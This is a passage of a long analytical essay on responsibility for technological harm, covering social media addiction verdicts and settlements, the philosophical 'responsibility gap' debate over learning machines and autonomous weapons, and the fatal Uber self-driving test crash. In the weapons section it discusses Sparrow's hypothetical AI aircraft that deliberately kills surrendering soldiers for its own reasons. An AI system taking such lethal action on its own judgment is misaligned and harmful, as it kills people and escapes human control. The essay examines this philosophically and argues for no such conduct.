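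Under California's substantial factor test, Kaley had to prove that the apps contributed to her injuries in more than a trivial way, even if they were not the only or main cause. She testified to years of all-day use, and an expert witness said that features such as autoplay could cause injuries like hers. But her medical records indicated emotional and physical abuse at home, and her therapist had never recorded social media as a factor. The abuse does not defeat her claim. It may have made her more susceptible, and under the eggshell skull rule a negligent company would have to pay for the additional harm it caused her, even if a less vulnerable girl would have suffered less. But the abuse makes it harder to tell whether the apps caused any additional harm. The evidence against YouTube looks weaker than the evidence against Instagram, since the company's data showed that she averaged about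 a minute a day on Shorts, its infinitely scrolling video feed. She did use ordinary YouTube from the age of six, however, and she blamed its autoplay.

The next plaintiff, a boy from Florida known as R.K.C., had a much weaker case against Meta. Meta said he had opened his accounts about six months before suing and averaged 8.5 minutes a day on Instagram. He settled with Google, TikTok and Snap, then dropped his claim against Meta in July without receiving any money from it. Another trial began in late October over two teenagers with depression, anxiety and eating disorders. All four companies settled with them, and Snap was the last to do so, on 2 November, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026). Companies may settle to avoid publicity or a bad precedent, so these settlements are poor evidence of what caused the plaintiffs' illnesses.

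### Whether the companies intended the harm

If every depressed teenager on Instagram recovered tomorrow and kept scrolling, no manager would try to make them unhappy again. Their depression is therefore a side effect, like the widow's dehydration in the home-care case.

Compulsive use is harder to classify as intended or merely foreseen. Suppose the same teenagers regained their self-control and halved their time on the app. A team with a target for time spent would notice the fall and look for a feature to reverse it. Its members might never think they were causing addiction, but they would be trying to win back hours that these teenagers had spent on the app only out of compulsion.

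Intended harm can be hard to separate from harm that is only foreseen. In 1967 the British philosopher Philippa Foot gave the example of a fat man stuck in the mouth of a cave. The people trapped behind him will drown unless they blast him out with dynamite. They could say that they intend only to blow him to pieces and that his death is a side effect. Foot thought this ridiculous, because the two are too close to separate. Keeping a child on an app all night is almost as close to depriving her of sleep, but much further from the depression that may develop months later. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* reports that Kuhl's June ruling counted "social media addiction" among Kaley's harms. A company could therefore have come close to intending the addiction while only foreseeing her other injuries.

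Foreseen harm still needs a justification. The doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas, permits an act with a foreseen bad effect if the act is otherwise permissible, the agent does not aim at the bad effect as an end or a means, and the good achieved outweighs it. The usual example contrasts a pilot who bombs a weapons factory knowing that some civilians nearby will die with one who bombs civilians to spread terror. Many versions of the doctrine also require the first pilot to accept some risk or burden to reduce the deaths.

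A company defending its feed this way can fairly point to the many teenagers who enjoy it, but it would have to justify each harmful feature as well as the product as a whole. Sending notifications to a 13-year-old at two in the morning does her very little good, and the company would lose little engagement by stopping. So some of these features are wrong under the doctrine, even if nobody intended harm.

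The law divides the ground between intention and carelessness more finely.

| State of mind | What the decision-makers think about the harm |
|---|---|
| Intention | They aim at it, as an end or as a means |
| Substantial certainty | They do not aim at it, but are practically sure it will happen |
| Recklessness | They are aware of a serious, unjustified risk and carry on |
| Negligence | They may be unaware of the risk, but reasonable people would have guarded against it |

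Whether Meta foresaw harm to teenagers depends on what its managers learned from its research. In 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* published an internal slide stating that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Meta replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues, and that on 11 of the 12 problems in the survey, more struggling girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt. The survey also relied on girls' own opinions about Instagram's effect on them. School districts suing Meta alleged in a 2025 filing that the company had run a stronger test in 2020, found that people who left Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and then dropped the project. Meta said it stopped because the method was flawed.

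Research can make managers aware of a serious risk even when it is too weak to prove harm. The company's honest options are then to run a better study, remove the feature, or explain why the benefit is worth the risk. If it does none of these and continues to raise engagement, it has moved from negligence to recklessness, even though its aim has not changed.

Harm from feeds might belong further up the table, because courts in civil cases treat a result as intended if the person knew it was substantially certain to follow. In *Garratt v. Dailey* (1955), a five-year-old boy moved a garden chair as a woman was about to sit down, and she fell and broke her hip. The Washington Supreme Court held that he had committed battery, an intentional wrong, if he knew with substantial certainty that she would try to sit where the chair had been, even if he did not want her to get hurt.

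Suppose a feed has ten million teenage users and seriously harms one in 1,000. The company can be sure that it will harm about 10,000 people, although each teenager's risk is only 0.1 per cent. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, advises courts to apply the substantial certainty rule only where the danger is to a particular victim or a small group in one area. Without that limit, every carmaker would count as an intentional wrongdoer, because it can be sure that some of its cars will kill someone.

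The limit makes sense for carmakers, who cannot tell which buyers will crash, but it is less convincing for a personalised feed. If a company can see from its records which 13-year-olds scroll until three o'clock every school night, it can identify many of the likely victims by account. A court might then treat continued night-time notifications to those accounts as intentional harm, at least for the lost sleep.

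Kaley's jury did not have to find that Meta meant to injure anyone, because "malice" in California also covers despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety. *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), a statement from Kaley's law firm, Social Media Victims Law Center, reports that Kuhl upheld the punitive damages against Meta because she saw substantial evidence of "a willful and conscious disregard" for minors' rights and safety. This is a finding of something like recklessness.

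Everyday speech blurs the difference between foreseeing harm and intending it. For *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003), the philosopher Joshua Knobe asked people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman who approves a profitable programme, knowing that it will harm the environment and not caring. 82 per cent said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. When the programme would help the environment instead, and the chairman still didn't care, only 23 per cent said that he helped intentionally. People seem to call a side effect intentional partly because they disapprove of it, which is a reason for caution about headlines saying that companies deliberately addicted children.

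### What the states obtained

State governments do not have to show that an app injured a particular child. New Mexico sued Meta under the state's consumer protection law and for public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the public's health or safety. The case concerned both addictive design and adults who used Meta's platforms to exploit children sexually. The New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026) reports that in March a jury found 75,000 violations of the consumer law and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million.

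In the second phase, a judge ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance and ordered the company to pay $567 million towards repairing the harm to young people's mental health. He also ordered five years of supervised changes, including time limits for minors and an end to overnight notifications. Nuisance law suits a continuing danger because a court can order the responsible party to reduce it. Meta's responsibility here is the duty to put things right, one of the five senses of responsibility in the home-care case.

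A much larger case ended on 26 August, eight days into a federal trial in Oakland. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* reported that Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion over ten years to 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and that Texas separately announced a settlement of more than $1 billion. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. Individuals and school districts can still pursue their own claims, and the agreement expressly sets no standard of care outside the participating jurisdictions. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reported that the judge approved it the same day.

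*Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General, 2026) lists the settlement's terms. Users under 18 will have a default limit of two hours a day and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either. Meta must also silence notifications at night and during school hours, remove filters that imitate cosmetic procedures, offer teenagers a feed that is not personalised, and accept an independent auditor.

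Only $12 billion of the money is guaranteed. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) explains that Meta owes the rest if its main rivals accept comparable restrictions and payments. Meta's daily limit for teenagers would then also drop to one hour. The condition has a reasonable purpose, since a teenager who reaches the limit on Instagram can open TikTok, but it also lets Meta delay its strictest measures until its competitors act.

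The guaranteed payments average $1.2 billion a year, about 0.6 per cent of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. They will not change with the number of teenagers who become ill. On Shavell's reasoning about incentives, they therefore give Meta no financial reason to make its feed safer, so any improvement has to come from the design changes, the auditor and the threat of further lawsuits. The design changes do not remove infinite scroll, the feature at the centre of Kaley's case.

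Some critics object that the settlement relies too heavily on parents. The default limits partly address this, because they still protect teenagers whose parents are not involved. False ages are a more serious weakness. Kaley joined Instagram before she was 13, so limits for teenagers would have protected her only if Meta had detected that she was a child. The settlement gives Meta a year to introduce a system that distinguishes between children under 13, teenagers and adults.

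## Autonomous weapons and the argument for a responsibility gap

Officials had legal advice against Robodebt, and Meta's managers had research on teenagers, so both had warnings they could have acted on. Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that people who make learning machines often have no such warning, because they cannot predict what the machines will do. If he is right, nobody will deserve blame for some of the harm these machines cause. Philosophers have tested the idea mainly on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each attack.

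### Why learning machines might leave nobody to blame

Matthias starts from the way people usually divide responsibility for machines. A manual describes how a machine will behave, and the operator answers for the results as long as it behaves that way. If it does not, the manufacturer answers instead. A learning machine upsets this division because its behaviour keeps changing after it leaves the factory. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

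1. A person can be responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot predict or control its behaviour.
3. The machine cannot be responsible either.
4. Therefore nobody is responsible for some of the harm that learning machines cause.

He more or less takes the third premise for granted and spends most of the paper on the second. The programmer of conventional software writes every line and can find the faulty one. In a neural network, the learned information is spread across a large table of numbers that nobody can read directly, so engineers have to infer it by testing. Some machines also learn by trial and error while in use, and their makers have to allow the mistakes the machines need to make to improve.

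One of his examples is a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the system will eventually minimize waiting times, but it could not have predicted or prevented this wait. In another example, a robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery and runs into a small child.

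Matthias thinks it is unrealistic to give up learning machines and unjust to blame people for what they could not control. He allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without advertising their dangers, but he treats that as separate from responsibility for the executive's missed meeting.

### A weapon that kills prisoners

Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) applies similar reasoning to war. He imagines an aircraft, directed by artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. He stipulates that the aircraft identified the soldiers correctly and had a reason for killing them, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge.

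The programmers deserve blame if they were negligent. But if they warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong people, responsibility passes to whoever sends it into battle anyway. If the weapon learns from experience, its choices may depend as much on that experience as on its original program. Blaming the programmers would then be like blaming parents for what their adult children do.

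Armies prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible for what an autonomous weapon does, as they do with artillery. An officer who orders a bombardment accepts the risk that shells will land off target, and answers for the deaths if they do. Sparrow accepts this comparison for the weapons that existed in 2007. He thinks it fails for a weapon that really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders then influence its actions without determining them.

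Sparrow argues that the remaining candidate, the machine itself, can be held responsible only if it can suffer when punished, and suffer in such a way that we would feel we had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. He doubts that any machine will meet this condition.

Sparrow concludes that such weapons are wrong to use, because a just war requires that somebody can answer for each death. Killing people without anyone answering for it treats them "like vermin". In his view, occasional accidents for which nobody is responsible are regrettable but tolerable, while a weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible is unacceptable. He makes a similar complaint about anti-personnel mines. Sending an autonomous weapon into battle would therefore be unfair either to the people it kills or to the officer who takes the blame.

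The argument depends heavily on the stipulation that the aircraft made no mistake. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* cites a United Nations report on Libya which says that a drone called the Kargu-2 may have hunted down retreating soldiers without any data link to its operator. If a drone like that attacked men who were surrendering, it would most likely be because its software had failed to recognise the surrender. Such a failure is much more like a stray shell than a pilot's decision to murder prisoners.

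### Four gaps and a wish for punishment

Readers disagree about what Matthias thought was missing, partly because he discussed moral responsibility and legal liability together. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, take him to be describing a gap in blame, which they distinguish from three other gaps. The examples in the table apply their definitions to a weapon.

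| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | Nobody intended the attack or could have foreseen it |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their own part in what happened | The officer cannot say why the weapon picked that target |
| Public accountability | Officials who can justify a decision to the public | The defence ministry cannot explain the attack to parliament, because the supplier keeps the software secret |
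| Active responsibility | People who recognise their duty to prevent harm and can carry it out | Engineers think only about range and accuracy, and operators lack the training to refuse a bad order |

Closing one of these gaps may leave another open. For example, a ministry could publish a complete account of an attack, which might show that nobody was to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that bureaucracies produced gaps like these long before machine learning. Robodebt used a fixed averaging rule with no machine learning, yet people who received its demands struggled to find an official who would justify them.

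The legal scholar John Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), thinks Matthias was more concerned with who would pay compensation, and focuses instead on punishment. Psychological experiments suggest that people want to punish those who break shared rules, even at some cost to themselves, and that they base the punishment on what the offender deserves rather than on what would deter others. Danaher argues that as robots do more, they will cause more harm, and injured people will look for someone to blame. But the robot cannot deserve punishment, and its makers often will not deserve it either. People will then want more punishment than anyone deserves, which Danaher calls the retribution gap.

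Danaher concedes that someone who believes strictly in giving people what they deserve need not mind that no one is punished, since no guilty person escapes. He worries that people whose wish to punish goes unsatisfied may turn on a scapegoat or lose faith in the courts. He also sees an opportunity for reformers who want criminal justice to aim to reduce harm instead of repaying it.

### Predicting one error and predicting a hundred

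Suppose an autonomous weapon kills a civilian by mistake once in every 10,000 uses, and an army uses it a million times. Its makers can closely estimate how many civilians it will kill, though they know almost nothing about which ones. Each use has only a 0.01 per cent chance of killing a civilian, so they cannot say beforehand whether a particular use will do so. Over a million uses, however, they should expect 100 deaths. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation is about 10, and there is roughly a 96 per cent chance that the total will be between 80 and 120. The chance that nobody will die is negligible.

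Matthias dismisses this kind of knowledge in a footnote. He writes that even if 97 per cent of lifts run within 1 per cent of their best performance, this "is not a guarantee against errors", so it does not help to settle who is responsible.

But a person can be responsible for harm without having been certain that it would happen. The law of negligence requires, at most, that they knew what kind of harm might happen and roughly how likely it was. The driver with epilepsy knew this, although she did not know that she would have a seizure that afternoon. An artillery officer also knows it, without knowing which shell will go astray.

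The argument for a gap therefore depends on an ambiguity in the word "predict". If it means predicting each output, the second premise is often true, since makers of learning machines usually cannot do this. But the first premise is then false, because people can be responsible for risks whose individual outcomes they could not predict. If "predict" means knowing the kind of harm and its approximate rate, the first premise is plausible, but the second is false for any machine properly tested in the conditions where it will be used.

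One of Matthias's own examples is a program that looks for lung cancer in places that have no experienced pathologist. Its designers have made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, but as a result it tells more healthy people that they are ill. Matthias says that the programmer has done the best he could and is not responsible for the false alarms, if everyone knows the program's limitations beforehand. He may well be right, but the reason is that the harm was worth accepting, not that the programmer failed to predict it.

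The second premise holds where nobody knows the error rate, which is more likely in war than in an office tower. To be 95 per cent confident that a weapon errs no more than once in 10,000 uses, testers would need about 30,000 realistic trials without an error. An enemy who changes uniforms or vehicles can make those results obsolete within a week. A weapon that continues to learn after release can change its error rate, so its makers would have to keep testing it.

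Errors may also cluster, because every copy of the weapon runs the same software. Suppose each unfamiliar situation, such as a village where farmers carry long tools, causes 20 deaths before anyone notices the problem. If five such situations are expected, the expected total is still 100, but 40 or 160 would not be surprising. The makers can still foresee civilian deaths, but their estimate of the number is much less reliable.

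An officer who doesn't know how often a lethal weapon kills the wrong people is not necessarily excused. Anyone who releases such a weapon without knowing this is at least aware of their ignorance, unlike staff at the hospital software company who may never have thought of comparing patients by race. A real gap in foresight requires something more unusual, such as a kind of harm that no reasonable test would have looked for. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous machines do not necessarily create a responsibility gap, but concedes that there may be one when the consequences are unforeseeable.

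Knowing the rate also weakens the case for a retribution gap. Danaher holds that people deserve punishment only if they acted with intention, recklessness or gross negligence, and he thinks the makers of unpredictable robots usually will not have. But a manufacturer that expects 100 deaths, knows of a cheap change that would prevent half of them and ships the weapon without it is reckless by ordinary standards.

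### What the commander controls

Matthias holds that responsibility requires control as well as foresight. Himmelreich (2019) replies that the argument for a responsibility gap wrongly assumes commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons inflict harm. An officer may be unable to redirect a weapon in flight, but can decide beforehand to keep it on the ground, confine it to a small area or send something else. If prisoners killed by the weapon would have lived had the officer chosen differently, the officer had some control over whether they died.

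Control of this kind cannot justify blame by itself. A recruiting sergeant could have turned away a man who murders a prisoner ten years later, but nobody blames the sergeant, because he had no particular reason to expect a murder. An officer who has read a weapon's test results, however, knows roughly what to expect from it. Himmelreich's reply is therefore much more convincing when the commander also knows the error rate.

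Philosophers on both sides have compared autonomous weapons with child soldiers. Sparrow says that children make enough of their own decisions to escape their commander's control, but do not understand enough to deserve full blame, so nobody can properly be held responsible for the people they kill. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* concludes instead that an officer who gives a child a gun is responsible if the child shoots civilians. The second conclusion is easier to accept, but it may not apply to machines. Sending a child into battle is wrong even if the child never fires a shot, and that is part of why we are angry at the officer. Using a machine is not obviously wrong in itself, especially if it replaces a less accurate weapon.

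In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Marcus Schulzke assigns responsibility to the whole chain of command instead of one officer. That makes sense, because a general may have approved the weapon, a colonel chosen the area and a captain launched it. Military law already holds commanders responsible for some crimes by their troops, but it is an imperfect model. Danaher cites the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, whom the Americans executed for atrocities his soldiers committed in the Philippines. Communications had broken down, and he allegedly did not know about the killings. A rule strict enough to guarantee that someone is held responsible for every wrongful harm a robot causes could lead to more convictions like his. Command responsibility is also hard to apply to autonomous weapons because it usually requires a subordinate to have committed a crime, and a machine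 cannot commit one.

Commanders can avoid many of these difficulties by limiting where they use a weapon. Seumas Miller argues that a weapon's unpredictability does not always rule out using it under restricted conditions, even if the weapon learns for itself. For example, a system that shoots down missiles over open sea has few ways to kill civilians, even if it behaves unpredictably.

Sparrow expected that requiring a person to approve each attack, a seemingly simpler solution, would work only for a time, because battles would become too fast for human decisions and enemies would jam the radio links. He added that approval means less when the person relies on a computer to identify the target. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives the example of a soldier who orders a drone to fire after it reports finding a terror suspect, when a manufacturing fault has in fact led it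 to the wrong man. Most people would hold the soldier somewhat responsible, but less so than if he had shot the man with a pistol.

In *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) sees a moral danger as well as a technical one. Filler considers the most pressing risk to be that commanders, under pressure to decide as fast as China's forces, will use machines as a pretext for giving up their own judgement. If Filler is right, the people who benefit from a responsibility gap may help create it. Lack of control is a poor excuse for an officer who gave up the chance to review targets, unless a superior ordered the change.

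### Blame for the act itself, and harm after due care

An officer who foresees a hundred deaths and could have prevented them is still not to blame for everything that a person who killed deliberately would be. Suppose the officer recklessly sends out a weapon with a known fault, and it bombs men who are surrendering. The officer has committed a grave wrong by taking an unjustified risk with their lives, but has not decided to kill them. A pilot who bombed the same men on purpose would be guilty of murder, but in this case nobody is. Danaher says the humans behind a machine may bear too little blame to match the harm.

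Whether this leaves a gap depends on whether the machine did anything comparable to murder. If its software misread a white flag, there was no decision to murder, so no one needs to be blamed for anything worse than recklessness. If the weapon really weighed the burden of guarding prisoners and chose to kill them, as in Sparrow's example, it is harder to dismiss the feeling that someone should answer for that choice.

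Some harm will also remain after everyone has taken due care. Suppose weapons aimed by soldiers would kill a civilian once in every 2,000 uses, and an autonomous weapon once in every 10,000. Over a million uses, the autonomous weapon would reduce the expected civilian deaths from 500 to 100. If the army has taken every reasonable precaution and the attacks are justified, about 100 civilians will die even though nobody has done wrong.

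Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compared deaths caused by autonomous weapons with those caused by bridges that collapse despite good engineering. According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, Simpson and Müller accept that sometimes nobody will be to blame, provided that society reduces both the total risk and the risk to each person, and sets its tolerance for failure "as low as technologically feasible". Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this assumes an answer to the hardest question, which is what counts as reasonable care. Engineers know the answer for a bridge, but nobody has settled it for software whose behaviour depends on a chain of manufacturers, programmers and users.

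The condition about each person matters for vulnerable people. Suppose that 10,000 of the million uses take place near people on crutches, which the weapon tends to mistake for rifles, and that 60 of the 100 deaths occur in those uses. The death rate is then one per 167 uses near people on crutches, against about one per 25,000 elsewhere. An army that has checked only the overall rate has not taken due care, so these deaths should not be classed with the bridge collapses.

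### Whether a gap would be a problem

Several sceptics deny that deaths for which nobody is blamed amount to a responsibility gap. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard disagrees both with pessimists who want to stop using autonomous systems and with optimists who want to bridge the gap. He thinks our practices of holding people responsible are flexible enough to deal with new technology. They are flexible, but they can adapt badly. A public determined to punish somebody for a drone strike may settle on the most junior operator, whether or not the operator deserves it.

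Peter Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, challenges those who believe in the gap to say more precisely when one arises and why it should concern anyone. Marc Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* (2025), replies that a gap nobody minds makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers no one. He is right about the word, since a gap implies that something is missing. But Königs could drop the word and say that for some deaths nobody is to blame and nobody needs to be, as we already say of deaths caused by lightning.

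Defenders of the gap therefore have to explain what blame would add. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that people who can avoid blame have less reason to prevent harm, and that victims lose a legitimate target for their anger. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* suggests that other practices can meet these needs. An engineer can repair a faulty program without anyone being punished, and a funeral can affirm the worth of the dead. But someone has to be willing to pay the engineer, which is less likely if nobody faces consequences for leaving the fault alone. The second suggestion is weaker still, because a funeral does not tell a dead man's parents why he died, which Sparrow thinks relatives are entitled to know.

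Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp think the debate should focus on inadequate control instead of missing blame. In their view, harm from an autonomous machine is either blameless or the fault of designers, manufacturers or regulators, so blame is never missing. Control may be inadequate, however, when a machine is riskier than it morally ought to be. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), by Veluwenkamp alone, proposes replacing the concept of a responsibility gap with two narrower ones, epistemic gaps and misalignments of control.

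This approach handles the hundred expected deaths better than searching for a culprit after each one. Regulators can require a lower error rate before the army buys the weapon, when the requirement can still prevent some of those deaths. Blame is still needed, however. If a minister approves a weapon that everyone knows is too dangerous, calling the result a control problem would seriously understate the minister's fault.

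Danaher later went further than the sceptics and argued in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that some gaps are welcome. People sometimes face choices in which every option is terrible, and handing such a choice to a machine can spare them the burden of having made it. This may help a doctor who has one ventilator and two dying patients. Sparing army officers that burden is worrying, because the discomfort of ordering a killing is one of the few things that make them hesitate. Filler fears that officers are already too ready to hand over their judgement.

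### Taking responsibility without being at fault

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. A bystander would feel sorry that it happened, but the driver feels something more personal because he was the one driving. Williams called this agent-regret. We would try to console the driver, but we would think badly of him if he dismissed the accident as bad luck.

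David Enoch concluded that a driver like this is not responsible immediately after the accident but can become responsible by taking responsibility, and ought to. *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* (Kiener, 2022) examines whether suitably placed people could become responsible for harm caused by AI just by declaring that they take responsibility for it. *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2015) proposes arranging this in advance. Someone would accept a prestigious post and agree in return to take the blame for whatever an autonomous weapon did, even if nothing else connected them to it.

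The usual objection is that nobody can create responsibility just by announcing it. This seems decisive against the idea that someone can come to deserve blame that way. If an innocent general volunteers to go to prison for a drone's error, he is still innocent, and imprisoning him would still be unjust. But people can take on duties by saying so, as they do when they make a promise. A general can promise to meet the families, open the records and have the fault repaired, and the families can then complain if he does not.

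Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2025), tries to meet the objection by arguing that the lorry driver was responsible. On Kiener's account, the driver owes the child's parents an answer because he caused a kind of harm that drivers have a duty to guard against. He may be able to give that answer by explaining that he took every care and that the accident was beyond his control, but he wrongs them if he refuses to say even that. Kiener calls this strict answerability, which, unlike strict liability, requires an explanation rather than a payment.

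When applied to AI, this makes too many people responsible instead of too few. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol designs a self-driving car's software, which sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road and speeds up. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly in the wet. Neither is at fault, and neither choice would have caused a crash alone, but together they cause one. Both are answerable for it, and in a real case testers, regulators and many others might be too. Kiener admits that it would be impractical to hold them all answerable, and unjust to pick out a few at random. A volunteer solves part of this problem, because others can hold that person answerable without choosing arbitrarily.

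Kiener also suggests that a fair system of answerability might leave no need for blame, unless an inquiry finds someone at fault. This is persuasive for deaths that occur despite due care. Bereaved parents could reasonably accept a truthful account from someone with the standing to give it. But the account has to be specific. If an officer can say only that the program gave the target a high score, the parents have someone to question but still do not know why their son died.

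### Whether compensation fills a gap in blame

Compensation is the easiest of these things to provide. Danaher thinks that strict liability, vicarious liability or a public insurance fund could compensate people harmed by robots without anyone having to prove fault. Matthias notes that taxes and insurance already spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. Even if he is right about blame, a court could still order compensation or a government could provide it.

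Payment also does not settle whether anyone was to blame. Suppose an army pays $5,000 for each civilian its weapon kills, and a better sensor costing $2 million would prevent 50 of the 100 expected deaths. The sensor would save the army only $250,000 in compensation, so the army would reject it on financial grounds. The officials who decided that 50 lives were not worth $40,000 each would deserve severe blame, even if every family were paid. Higher payments would give the army more reason to install the sensor, but the families would still be entitled to hear that someone had done wrong.

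Compensation comes closest to being enough when everyone took due care. The dead civilians' families have suffered a loss for other people's purposes, and it is fair that those people should compensate them. Because no one did wrong, the families are not denied anything they were owed when no one is blamed.

American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan paid some bereaved families without admitting liability. Families cannot tell from such a payment whether a soldier was careless or merely unlucky. A fund that pays without proof of fault also removes the lawsuit in which a family might have discovered the fault. Such a fund should therefore come with an independent investigation that has access to the weapon's test results and records of what its operators knew.

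## Driver-assistance crashes: who is blamed when the machine cannot be

A car that partly drives itself usually has a person in the driver's seat, so when it kills someone, there is nearly always a human to blame. The danger is that this person may take blame that belongs partly to the company that designed the system, which is almost the opposite of a responsibility gap. After a fatal crash in Arizona in 2018, the driver was convicted of a crime and prosecutors did not charge the company. After another in Florida in 2019, a jury put two-thirds of the fault on the driver, but Tesla, which made the car, now faces a $243 million judgment.

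### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, when a Volvo hit her at 39 miles an hour and killed her. Uber was using the car to test its self-driving software. Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to supervise the software and take over in an emergency, sat in the driver's seat.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates such accidents for the federal government. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. It classified her first as a vehicle and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist. Each time the label changed, it stopped using her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving into the car's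 path. Uber had also not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. This was foreseeable, because Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and its drivers had occasionally encountered people crossing mid-block.

The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to delay hard braking for one second, in case the alarm was false or the driver took over. After that second, the software would brake hard only if this could prevent the crash entirely, and by then it could not. The Volvo's own emergency braking system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe, according to the manufacturer's simulations. Uber had switched that system off because its radar might interfere with the test equipment.

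Vasquez had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. The NTSB concluded from her phone records that she was streaming a television show, although her lawyers later said she was looking at work messages on a different phone. She looked up about a second before the impact. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

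Five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. Cameras recorded the drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. The company had no safety division, and the manager responsible for safety had no experience in safety management.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, along with Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly while impaired by drugs. The agency does not assign blame, and federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, but readers can mistake a "probable cause" for a verdict. The label singles out Vasquez's inattention, though both that and Uber's decision to disable the car's automatic emergency braking may have been necessary for Herzberg's death.

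Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment on 28 July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023). Prosecutors had already declined to charge Uber, according to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*. The company settled privately with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash.

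At the hearing, the prosecutor said that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Her lawyer replied that with nobody else in the car, a crash was bound to happen eventually. They could both be right, because the prosecutor was describing Vasquez's duty and her lawyer was describing what Uber should have foreseen. But the judge was sentencing only Vasquez, and a criminal court cannot convict someone of part of an offence and assign the rest to her employer.

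### Why people supervise automation badly

Researchers studying air traffic control, aviation and industrial monitoring have found that people pay less attention to a machine once they rely on it. They call this automation complacency. The problem gets worse as the machine improves, because a supervisor who almost never sees a failure is less likely to notice the next one. The NTSB had blamed earlier Tesla crashes partly on drivers who relied too heavily on the automation.

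Suppose a crude system fails once every ten hours, and its drivers, who expect trouble, catch 95 per cent of the failures. Over 10,000 hours it fails 1,000 times and crashes 50 times. A better system fails once every 1,000 hours, but its drivers have relaxed and catch only half of the failures. Over the same 10,000 hours it fails ten times and crashes five times. The better system crashes a tenth as often, yet an investigator who looks at its five crashes one by one will find an inattentive driver in each and may conclude that the drivers are the problem. A company that has measured how often its drivers miss a failure can predict those five crashes in advance.

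This does not excuse everything a driver does. Earlier in the same trip, Vasquez had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. The NTSB called this deliberate, but also called her prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. She chose to look away, and Uber should have expected that some of its drivers would.

When Uber resumed testing nine months after the crash, it put two people in each car and used a camera system that sent an alert when the driver looked away for several seconds. It also changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. Uber could evidently afford these measures, so it is hard to argue that a reasonable company would have tested without any of them before the crash.

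### The moral crumple zone

The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system often protects the technology and its makers by absorbing the blame for a failure. This happens when the machine has taken over most of the control but people's ideas of who is responsible have not caught up. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. After ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly by hand in confusing conditions. They made serious errors, which became the main focus of many accounts of the crash.

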